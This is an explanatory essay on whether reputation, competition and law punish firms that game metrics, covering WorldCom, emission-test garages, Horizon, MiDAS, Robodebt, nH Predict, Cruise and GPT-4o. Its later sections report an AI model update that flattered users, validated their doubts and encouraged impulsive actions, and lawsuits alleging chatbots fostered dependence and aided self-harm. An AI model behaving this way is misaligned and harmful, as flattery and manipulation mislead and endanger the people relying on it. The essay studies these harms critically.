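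When companies falsified their accounts, lost reputation made up a larger share of their losses if they spent money on research or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. This fits the explanation, because partners of such companies depend more on promises that are hard to write into a contract.

If reputation protects only trading partners, the law has to do more to protect everyone else. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that penalties should be much larger when the victims are third parties. In their sample, companies paid 0.31 percent of their value in fines and compensation for harming customers or investors, but only 0.19 percent for harming third parties. They note that banks have since paid far larger penalties for manipulating interest rates and currency markets.

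The rule has exceptions, because some people care about harm to strangers. A study of 335 foreign subsidiaries over nine years found that reports of pollution, sweatshops or corruption at the parent company hurt sales abroad, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Yes corporate social misbehavior harms your brand globally*. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) describes Cornell research that found workers at all levels of seniority and pay were more likely to quit after their employer's violations, from fraud to environmental damage.

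These two studies are good evidence that a company can lose business by harming outsiders. But lost sales or more resignations may still cost the company less than ending the practice. The Cornell researchers found that more workers left when penalties came close together or from several states. Some of the reputational loss may therefore depend on legal penalties, and that part can't replace them.

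Shapira and Zingales argue that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. A resident near DuPont's plant who develops kidney cancer can't know whether PFOA caused it, and a company can exploit that doubt. The same doubt affects even trading partners, because a customer who isn't sure a product harmed her may keep buying it.

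### How much of the loss is real?

The large ratios of reputational loss to fines now look doubtful. De Batz and Kočenda (2024), in *Financial crime and punishment*, combined 480 estimates from 111 studies of how share prices react to news of financial crime. They concluded that publication bias exaggerates the published falls more than threefold, because studies that find a large effect are more likely to appear in print.

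Reputational loss is what remains of the total fall after the other losses are subtracted, so even a modest error in the total can change it a lot. If the $152.5 billion fall in the American study were only a third as large, about $51 billion, legal penalties and the correction of false accounts would explain all of it, leaving no reputational loss. If the fall in the British study were a third as large, the reputational loss would be about equal to the fines and compensation.

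That is probably too harsh on the American study. The threefold exaggeration is an average across many studies, and de Batz and Kočenda find in their working paper that investors react especially strongly to accounting fraud and to crimes in countries such as the United States. Companies that cheat their trading partners probably suffer a reputational loss, but 7.5 or nine times the legal penalty is likely too high an estimate for most of them.

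Investors may also forgive a first offense. Griffith University's *When scandal doesn’t hurt enough* describes research on Japanese companies, which found that investors demanded higher returns only after several scandals in a short period. If a company's one harmful practice stayed hidden for twenty years, its exposure would count as only one scandal.

### What happens to the managers

Managers held responsible for falsifying accounts usually lose their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 cases from 1978 to 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28 percent, and the jail sentences averaged 4.3 years. Many also lost money on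 their shares in the company.

The 93 percent figure covers only people the authorities identified, so it excludes managers who escaped blame. Estimates of how many chief executives lose their jobs after serious misreporting range from 29 to 88 percent. Most of the cases are also old, and according to CPA Practice Advisor, changed enforcement priorities eased the consequences of misreporting after 2003.

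These managers were also unusually easy to catch while still in office, because false accounts tend to come to light within a few years. If one manager in ten leaves a company each year, 73 percent of those who started a practice are still there after three years, but only 12 percent after twenty. By the time the press began covering PFOA, most of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired.

The managers who replace them may have little reason to end the practice. A new executive who discovers an old problem can report it and face the consequences now, or leave it for a successor. Of the 1,433 executives named in the false accounting cases, 402 had joined after the misreporting began.

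### Who can take their business elsewhere?

The likely reputational loss from metric gaming therefore depends on who is harmed and what they can withdraw:

| What the company does | Who is harmed | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Inflates its profits | Investors and lenders | Their money |
| Sells unsuitable financial products | Customers | Future business |
| Cheats on a car's emissions test | Buyers, and people who breathe the exhaust | Buyers can change brands, the others have nothing to withdraw |
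| Refuses valid insurance claims | Patients | Their policy, if they chose it themselves |
| Saves money by polluting | Neighbors | Usually nothing |
| Maximizes time spent on a free app | Users | Their attention |
| Sells inaccurate software for screening job applicants | Applicants | Nothing |

Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so a patient who wants to leave an insurer that wrongly refused her claim may have to change jobs or persuade her employer to switch insurers.

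A free app makes money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. Users can hurt the company by leaving, but only in large numbers, and each one who leaves may lose touch with friends who stay. Advertisers aren't harmed when an app keeps teenagers awake at night, and they may even benefit because they can show more ads. The company is therefore likely to lose less from a damaged reputation than a bank that cheats its depositors.

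Job applicants are in an even weaker position. The software company's customer is the employer, who may be pleased with a product that sorts thousands of applications overnight. If the software wrongly rejects a good candidate, the employer never finds out how well she would have done the job. She may not know that software rejected her or who made it, and she may face the same product when she applies elsewhere.

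## Which firms does the record leave out?

A list of punished companies includes only those that got caught and still had money to pay. Three kinds of firms are missing from it, which affects how convincing the evidence for eventual punishment looks.

The most obvious omission is firms that gamed their metrics and were never caught. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of fraud at large American companies goes undetected in normal times. Leaving these firms out makes punishment look more certain than it is.

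The record leaves out honest rivals because they did nothing to deserve a penalty. Some of them lost customers or closed while the gaming firm was still growing. Their absence also makes delayed penalties seem more effective than they are, because a large fine in the eighth year looks like justice even if the firm that pays it has no competitors left.

The list also lacks gaming firms that dissolved, or moved their liabilities elsewhere, before they were penalized. Their absence can bias the record either way. Leaving out an owner who escaped by paying out the profits and closing the company makes the reply look too strong. But the reply looks too weak if the record omits a company that collapsed because of its own gaming, since the collapse did it more harm than any fine could have.

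In fairness to the reply, the record also leaves out executives who considered gaming their metrics but were deterred. A list of offenders can't show how many there are.

### A penalty larger than the gain

Suppose two firms each sell $100 million a year. The honest one grows by 10 percent a year. The other games its metrics and grows by 15 percent. After t years, the honest firm's share of their joint sales is

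1 / (1 + (1.15 / 1.10)^t)

| After | Gaming firm's sales ($ million) | Honest firm's sales ($ million) | Honest firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 years | 175 | 146 | 45.6% |
| 5 years | 201 | 161 | 44.5% |
| 8 years | 306 | 214 | 41.2% |

Outsiders expose the gaming firm after eight years. By then it has sold $321 million more than it would have at 10 percent growth. If it keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit, it has gained $32 million. A court fine of $64 million would take twice that gain, but the firm would still have 59 percent of the two firms' combined sales. It would have to lose 30 percent of its sales to be level with its rival again. If both firms grow by 10 percent from then on, their shares stay the same. Even if they swapped growth rates, the honest firm would need another eight years to catch up.

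The honest firm may not survive until the exposure. Many businesses need a minimum share of the market to cover fixed costs such as a network or a sales force. If the honest firm must close when its share falls below 45 percent, it closes in the fifth year, about three years before the exposure. By the time the firm that gamed its metrics is fined, it has no competitor and may be able to recover some of the fine by raising prices.

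The result depends heavily on the difference in growth. If gaming added only one percentage point a year, the honest firm would stay above 45 percent for 22 years, and most penalties would arrive in time to save it.

### WorldCom's competitors

The American telephone company WorldCom paid other networks to carry its customers' calls and data. From 1999 to 2002 it understated these costs by almost $7 billion, partly by recording them as investments, and so looked like one of the most efficient companies in its industry. Its internal auditors discovered the fraud. WorldCom announced the first correction in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy a month later with $41 billion of debt.

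Sadka (2006), in *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*, explains how false accounts can hurt companies that report honestly. Investors become suspicious if a firm reports low costs but doesn't expand or cut its prices, so the managers have to act as if the low costs were real. In Sadka's model, producing q units costs cq². A firm that can't influence the market price P earns the most by producing P/(2c) units. If its managers report a lower cost f instead of c, they have to produce P/(2f) units, and the firm's true profit is

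P²(2f − c) / (4f²)

In the model, a firm that claims half its true cost makes no profit, and its extra output lowers the price for everyone else. Honest firms earn P²/(4c), so a 10 percent fall in the price cuts their profit by 19 percent. Knowing that the accounts are false doesn't help them, because the price has still fallen.

Industry figures fit this account. Between 1999 and 2001, smaller companies took business from the three largest. AT&T's market share fell from 40.4 to 37.5 percent and Sprint's from 9.8 to 9.3 percent, while WorldCom's barely moved, from 23.7 to 23.5 percent. Operating margins fell from 32 to 30 percent at AT&T and from 30 to 25 percent at Sprint. AT&T's former chief executive, Michael Armstrong, later told the Wall Street Journal that the fraud had led AT&T into bad decisions, including cutting 20,000 jobs and breaking up the company.

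WorldCom also misled its competitors about demand. Sidak, in *The Failure of Good Intentions*, traces a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days to the chief scientist of a WorldCom subsidiary. That rate, a twelvefold increase every year, was wildly exaggerated. But companies kept their traffic figures secret, and WorldCom ran more than a third of the internet's main long-distance links, so its executives seemed to be in a position to know. Competitors spent billions of dollars on unneeded cables.

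Both accounts probably blame WorldCom for too much. Armstrong had his own record to defend, and Sidak discloses that telecommunications companies paid for part of the analysis. Sidak also says there was excess capacity partly because engineers had learned to send more than a hundred channels through a fiber that once carried two. Sadka points out that margins did not fall at two Canadian telephone companies in the same years, but two companies are a weak comparison for an industry in a price war.

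AT&T and Sprint lost ground to WorldCom, whose success was partly invented, even though its false accounts were exposed within about three years. WorldCom was also losing money as it competed with them. An insurer that refuses valid claims really does save money, so it could keep up similar pressure on its rivals for much longer.

WorldCom's growth may be part of a wider pattern. Kedia and Philippon (2005), in *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, found that companies hire and invest too much during periods of suspicious accounting. If the pattern is wider, honest competitors in other industries have probably also faced rivals that used false figures to expand.

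### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of the test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't win customers by charging less. But they can pass a car that should fail, and its owner may then come back for repairs, which bring in far more money than the test.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars fail, that increase means about one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

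Because garages in crowded areas might simply see cleaner cars, Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Nearby competitors had no such effect on garages that test only their owner's fleet, such as police cars, and so don't compete for customers. Among the other garages, the effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, but hardly at all in newer ones. Both findings suggest that garages were bending the rules to keep customers.

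New garages responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. They had little time to earn a reputation for honest work, since 40 percent of them stopped testing within a year.

The study doesn't separate strict garages from lenient ones among those that closed, so it can't show that honesty drove anyone out of business. It does show that a list of punished garages would reveal little about cheating. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109, affecting about 1.5 percent of garages. Earlier studies of an older test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

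Over the four years, 2,234 garages left the market, or about 560 a year, more than eight for every license the state revoked in 2010. Ordinary business failure therefore affects which garages remain much more than punishment does, and drivers are more likely to return to a garage that passes their car. The market, which is supposed to punish bad products, rewards gaming here because the customer benefits from it and other people breathe the exhaust.

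Carmakers may face similar pressure. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked stronger competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

### Can honest firms hold out?

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people blame greed for conduct that often spreads through competition. Suppose one manufacturer cuts its costs by employing children, or by bribing customs officers to reduce its import duties. It can then lower its prices, which reduces every competitor's income. Owners who would like to behave ethically then have less money to spend on doing so. If their profits were already thin, they must copy the practice or close.

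Some economists expect investors and customers to correct this in the long run, but Shleifer doubts it. A company that refuses to manipulate its earnings pays more to raise money than one that does, and it might not remain independent "long enough for reality to intervene". In the example of the two firms, the honest one closes in the fifth year, three years before the other is exposed.

Yet Shleifer is optimistic, arguing that competition also makes societies richer, and that richer people are willing to pay more for ethical behavior, both as customers and through governments that enforce the rules. This is plausible over generations, and developed countries do ban child labor. But it does little to help an honest firm that is losing customers this year. And when harm is concealed, customers can't tell which firms deserve the extra money.

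Other economists dispute the pessimistic half of the argument. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) use a theoretical model to show that intense competition does not drive out the ethics of suppliers who judge their conduct by its consequences. They add that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and nonprofits, which might therefore need protection. In another model, Thanassoulis finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specializing, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. For example, an honest garage might survive by attracting drivers who want to know what is wrong with their cars.

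These models are a good reason to doubt that competition always ruins honest firms, but they assume that owners recognize an ethical choice when they face one. An executive who doesn't know about the harm sees no dilemma, and the company still grows.

### Bills that nobody can collect

A company can't pay more than it has, so the condition for deterrence has to use the smaller of L, the legal penalty, and A, the value of the company's assets when the penalty is due. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court orders.

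Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care, because they would never pay for the full harm. The model is about individuals, but Shavell thinks many of its conclusions should apply to firms.

Only a penalty above $343 million would deter the careless insurer that had a one-third chance of exposure after eight years. If the insurer has only $150 million when the penalty is due, a penalty of any size costs it at most $23 million in expectation, discounted to the start. Its gains are worth $53 million, so increasing the penalty would not deter it.

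Shavell analyzes the remedy of letting people engage in a risky activity only if they have a minimum amount of assets. But this could keep out careful small firms along with careless ones, and so protect established companies from competition.

Large companies can also reduce what a court can collect. They can pay high dividends during a long lawsuit, buy their most dangerous materials from small suppliers with few assets, or move a risky business into a separate company. DuPont did the last of these in 2015, when it spun off its PFOA business as a new company, Chemours, shortly before losing the first trial over the chemical.

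Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for the spin-off, and the judge warned that it would not necessarily shield DuPont. The plaintiffs still got their $670 million settlement two years later. The spin-off is therefore a better example of a company escaping attention than of one escaping its debts. DuPont began to refer journalists' questions about the trials to Chemours, saying that the matter was not DuPont's business. Shapira and Zingales see a similar pattern at Union Carbide, the company responsible for the Bhopal gas disaster in India.

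Spin-offs also make penalties harder to count. If Chemours pays for damage that DuPont's managers caused, a researcher who searches only for DuPont's name will underestimate the penalty for the 1984 decision.

### Who is left after exposure?

WorldCom survived its exposure. It changed its name to MCI and reorganized under Chapter 11, an American bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reduces its debts. Sidak warned that a company freed from its debts could undercut equally efficient rivals, and argued that regulators should investigate whether WorldCom was still fit to hold its licenses. The government was pursuing the company for fraud, but it was also a customer and helped keep it in business. Sadka reports that WorldCom's revenue from federal contracts grew by about $270 million after the bankruptcy filing.

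Its sales nevertheless fell by 15 percent in 2003, compared with 9 percent at AT&T and 7 percent at Sprint. Relative to AT&T, it lost about 7 percent, roughly what it had gained on AT&T between 1999 and 2001. This is a crude comparison because it compares market share with total sales and leaves out 2002. But it suggests that exposure can undo a competitive advantage if it comes quickly enough, although exposure could not restore the jobs of the 20,000 people AT&T had dismissed.

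Competitors don't always gain from an exposure at first. On the day after WorldCom's announcement, shares in AT&T and Sprint fell by 4.7 percent more than the market's movement would predict, according to Sidak. Investors seem to have given more weight to what the fraud revealed about the industry than to the chance that the two companies would win WorldCom's customers.

One could reply that in the study by Karpoff and colleagues, about half of the companies that falsified their accounts failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. But a company can also leave the exchange because another company buys it. To find out how many failed because of the exposure, researchers would have to compare them with equally troubled companies that nobody exposed. Large, profitable companies can survive very expensive scandals, as Volkswagen did.

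Rivals clearly benefited in some other cases. Other auditors won Arthur Andersen's clients, though nothing shows that they had been more honest. Waymo, which outlasted its less cautious rival Cruise, is a better example of a careful company that came out ahead. But Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which could pay for years of cautious testing. This fits Shleifer's view that richer competitors can spend more on ethical conduct. A careful company without such an owner might have run out of money before Cruise lost its license.

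## How long did harmful automated decision systems run before they were stopped?

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. In Britain, courts convicted people using evidence from a faulty accounting system from 1999 to 2015. Both systems did serious harm, so the severity of the harm alone can't explain how quickly someone intervenes.

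The six systems below all made decisions about people, or supplied the figures behind those decisions, with little human checking. Public records give at least rough dates for both the harm and its exposure. Because these cases are famous and well documented, their average lag would not be representative of harmful systems in general.

RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords. Nobody can say when the alleged harm began, so its duration can't be measured. Pooling landlords' data can push up rents only once enough landlords in a city follow the same recommendations. ProPublica described the software in October 2022, and the US Justice Department sued in August 2024. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to restrict its use of competitors' data, without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing.

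The exposure dates in the table are those of the first prominent news report or lawsuit about the harm, except for Cruise, where the date is the day the regulator saw the full video. GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, appears twice because the lawsuits over it concern much more than the one faulty update.

| System and operator | Harm begins | Exposure | Halt | Sanction or redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
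| Horizon, Post Office (public) | 1999 | May 2009 | Last convictions in 2015, software still in use | £57.75 million settlement in December 2019, then £1,666 million in redress by July 2026 |
| MiDAS, State of Michigan (public) | October 2013 | April 2015 | August 2015 | About $21 million in refunds, $20 million settlement in October 2022 |
| Robodebt, Australian government (public) | 2015 by hand, 2016 automated | December 2016 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, A$112 million settlement in 2021, A$475 million more agreed in 2025 |
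| nH Predict, UnitedHealth (firm) | By spring 2022 (alleged) | March 2023 | No court has ordered one | None, lawsuit pending |
| Robotaxis, Cruise (firm) | October 2, 2023 | October 13, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | About $2.1 million in fines in 2024 |
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI (firm) | April 24, 2025 | Within days | April 28–29, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in general, OpenAI (firm) | From May 2024 (alleged) | August 2025 | February 2026 | None, lawsuits pending |

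### Three public bodies

Britain's subpostmasters run local post offices as self-employed contractors, and their contracts required them to repay money missing from their branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon made money seem to be missing when it was not. In the Post Office's books, repayments of these false shortfalls appeared as recovered losses and guilty pleas as solved thefts.

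The Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people over about 15 years, according to GB News' *'Sums this country up'*. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts all wrongful prosecutions, including those by other authorities, at about 1,000. The official inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides. According to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), it also found that several senior people at the Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

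Many subpostmasters later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else had this problem. They couldn't check, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the detailed records. In May 2009 *Computer Weekly* magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and other victims realized they were not alone. More than ten years later, in December 2019, the High Court found in a lawsuit by 555 people that bugs had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021.

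By July 31, 2026, about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The average was about £125,000 each, although people with convictions received far more than most others. The government is the Post Office's only shareholder, so taxpayers are paying. Hyde (2026) points out in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that lawyers and litigation funders also took a large part of some settlements.

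As a private company, Fujitsu might have expected the market to punish it. It accepts a moral responsibility to contribute, but a minister said in March 2026 that the amount would be set only after the inquiry's final volume, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). At an earlier UK parliamentary hearing, a committee chair was astonished that Fujitsu had made "literally zero provision" for the payment. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that MPs urged the company in June 2026 to make an interim payment immediately.

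Fujitsu kept the Post Office as a customer. GB News reports that the Post Office signed a £41 million contract with the company to maintain Horizon, and Black Country Radio's *Post Office agrees fresh extension to scandal-hit Fujitsu Horizon deal* says the current extension runs to March 2027. The Post Office says it wants to leave Horizon as soon as possible, but a business that keeps its accounts on one supplier's software can't easily leave that supplier, even after a national scandal.

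Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared the earnings that workers and employers had reported and flagged mismatches as possible fraud. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer within about ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Michigan then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

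MiDAS did very well on the agency's own measures. Suspected fraud rose about fivefold, and income from penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, according to the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. A later state review found that 85 percent of the 40,195 accusations the software made alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which a person took some part. The error rate was much lower when a person was involved, but thousands of innocent workers were still accused in those cases.

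After many clients brought in the same kind of letter, lawyers for the unemployed sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped its fully automatic findings that August. The state refunded about $21 million but argued in a separate class action that the victims had no right to damages. Michigan's Supreme Court did not reject that argument until July 2022, and the state settled for $20 million three months later.

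Robodebt was simpler still. Australia's welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she appears to have claimed benefits dishonestly. She then has to find old payslips to prove she owes nothing.

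The government expected Robodebt to produce large savings in the federal budget, and automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. With so many people affected, recipients soon began comparing their letters online. By December 2016, within months of the automated rollout, newspapers were covering the false debts.

The government kept using averaged income to claim debts for almost three more years. In 2017 a tribunal member began ruling that averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings and the government never appealed them, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep sending letters to everyone else. It gave up the method only in November 2019, just before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging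 might be unlawful.

By then the government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, which it repaid. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, or 15 cents for each dollar wrongly taken. In September 2025, after the royal commission's findings, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

These three cases are good evidence of how long harm can stay hidden and how long it can continue once known. They are much weaker evidence for judging the selection argument, because no rival agency lost customers to Michigan's unemployment agency, and Australians can't take their benefit claims to another government. The penalties also fell on taxpayers, including the people who had received the false debts.

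### UnitedHealth and the patients who don't appeal

nH Predict estimates how many days of rehabilitation an elderly patient should need after leaving the hospital, by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns the company that built it. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023, eight months after the news site STAT reported on the algorithm. The class could include thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

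Length of stay was the measure that looked good. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Potter writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

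The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case claim that about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. News reports often call this the tool's error rate, but the error rate among all denials is probably lower, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. The share of patients who appeal is more important, and the plaintiffs put it at about 0.2 percent. At these rates, if UnitedHealth denied 10,000 requests, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Even if only a tenth of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, there would be about 55 uncorrected mistakes for every corrected one.

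But the 0.2 percent appeal rate may be far too low. Potter also cites 2023 figures for all private Medicare plans, in which patients appealed about 12 percent of denied requests and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. With a 12 percent appeal rate and the plaintiffs' 90 percent success rate, 1,080 of the 10,000 denials would be reversed, and wrongly refusing care would be much less profitable. The two appeal rates cover different groups of patients and decisions, and only UnitedHealth's records can show which is closer to the actual rate for nH Predict.

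Those records are coming out slowly. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about the algorithm. The case was still undecided in late September 2026, three and a half years after STAT's first article. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar suit, so customers of either insurer could not have escaped the alleged harm by switching to the other.

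### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, measured its progress in driverless miles and reported in 2023 that its cars had crashed less often than human drivers. On October 2 of that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled toward the curb.

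The crash was public knowledge at once, but the dragging was briefly concealed. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played them a video without mentioning the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees already knew about it, and that a poor internet connection may have kept the regulators from seeing the end of the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it first saw the full footage on October 13. It suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later.

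Cruise paid only about $2.1 million in fines, all for incomplete or false reporting: $112,500 to California, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case. It also reached a private settlement with the injured woman. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause. Still, losing the permits clearly cost Cruise far more than the fines did, and a regulator can suspend a product without working out how much the misconduct earned.

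### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes metric gaming that nobody seems to have intended. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

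Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought something felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. It decided to release the update based on the good results.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model had also supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's instructions in response. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

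Of the six cases, this one best supports the reply to the selection argument. The harm came to light within days, and the company stopped it without a fine or a court order. That was easier than usual because anyone could reproduce the fault by typing a question, and OpenAI could easily restore the old version. A slight increase in flattery would have pleased users just as much and drawn much less attention.

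### The lawsuits over chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. His parents' lawsuit therefore concerns the older GPT-4o, the version OpenAI later restored. They found his conversations with it on his phone. They sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

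OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company's answer to the lawsuit called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. A jury may find causation very hard to decide, because a person who confides in a chatbot is often already in distress and no one can know what would have happened without it.

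In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with the Raines'. In their petition, published with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent on it, citing its memory for intimate details, human mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. They also note that ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025. If the plaintiffs are right, some of ChatGPT's growth came from the dependence that harmed them.

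The court granted the petition in February 2026, combining twelve cases and pausing them all until a coordinating judge was appointed. Raine's father had opposed the combination, which put his six-month-old case on hold along with newer ones. Combining cases saves work, prevents contradictory rulings and can be cheaper for each family, but it can also lengthen the sanction lag for whoever sued first. In April 2026, however, a federal judge declined to pause a wrongful-death case over two deaths to wait for the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

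Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints against the company in two days, including a proposed class action on behalf of children over the use of their data. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Such a claim may be easier to prove than a private one, because a state can seek penalties for a misleading statement without showing that it caused a particular death. New Mexico used a similar approach to win a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over child safety.

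The alleged harms now go beyond dependence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Another plaintiff says the chatbot encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

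No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths. On December 1, 2026, more than fifteen months after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, saying that few people still chose it. Models stay on the market for only a year or two, so a court may rule on one long after the company has replaced it.

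An earlier case did end in a payment. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, in the first U.S. wrongful-death suit of its kind. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle that suit and several others. They did not disclose the terms, so other companies can't use the settlement to estimate what a similar death would cost them.

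### What the fast cases had in common

In the cases where someone intervened quickly, outsiders could see both the harm and its source, as when a car dragged a woman in a city street or a chatbot gave thousands of people the same ridiculous praise in one weekend. In the slower cases, victims saw only their own losses, such as a shortfall in a subpostmaster's branch or the end of a patient's coverage. In Britain, Michigan and Australia, the operator also told people that they had made the mistake or committed a crime, which gave those who half believed it little reason to look for other victims.

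The slow cases tended to be exposed when one outsider met many victims. *Computer Weekly* gathered the cases of seven subpostmasters, and lawyers in Michigan saw many clients. Robodebt's victims found each other online within months, which would have been hard for subpostmasters in 2000. Social media probably helps people detect harms sooner when victims are willing to discuss them in public, but it helps less when victims are ashamed of being accused of fraud.

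Exposure did not stop Robodebt because the Australian government, which could have stopped it, was also running it. Stopping would have meant giving up savings the government had already budgeted, whereas California's regulator had nothing to lose by suspending Cruise. UnitedHealth would likewise have to pay for more days of care if it dropped nH Predict, while OpenAI gave up almost nothing when it restored the old version of GPT-4o. What the decision-maker stood to lose by stopping seems to explain the delay after exposure at least as well as the publicity does.

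Correcting individual mistakes can also help keep the rule that produced them in place, and a low rate of complaints then looks like satisfaction. Robodebt continued after tribunal rulings against it, and an insurer whose denial is reversed can still use the same method on the next patient.

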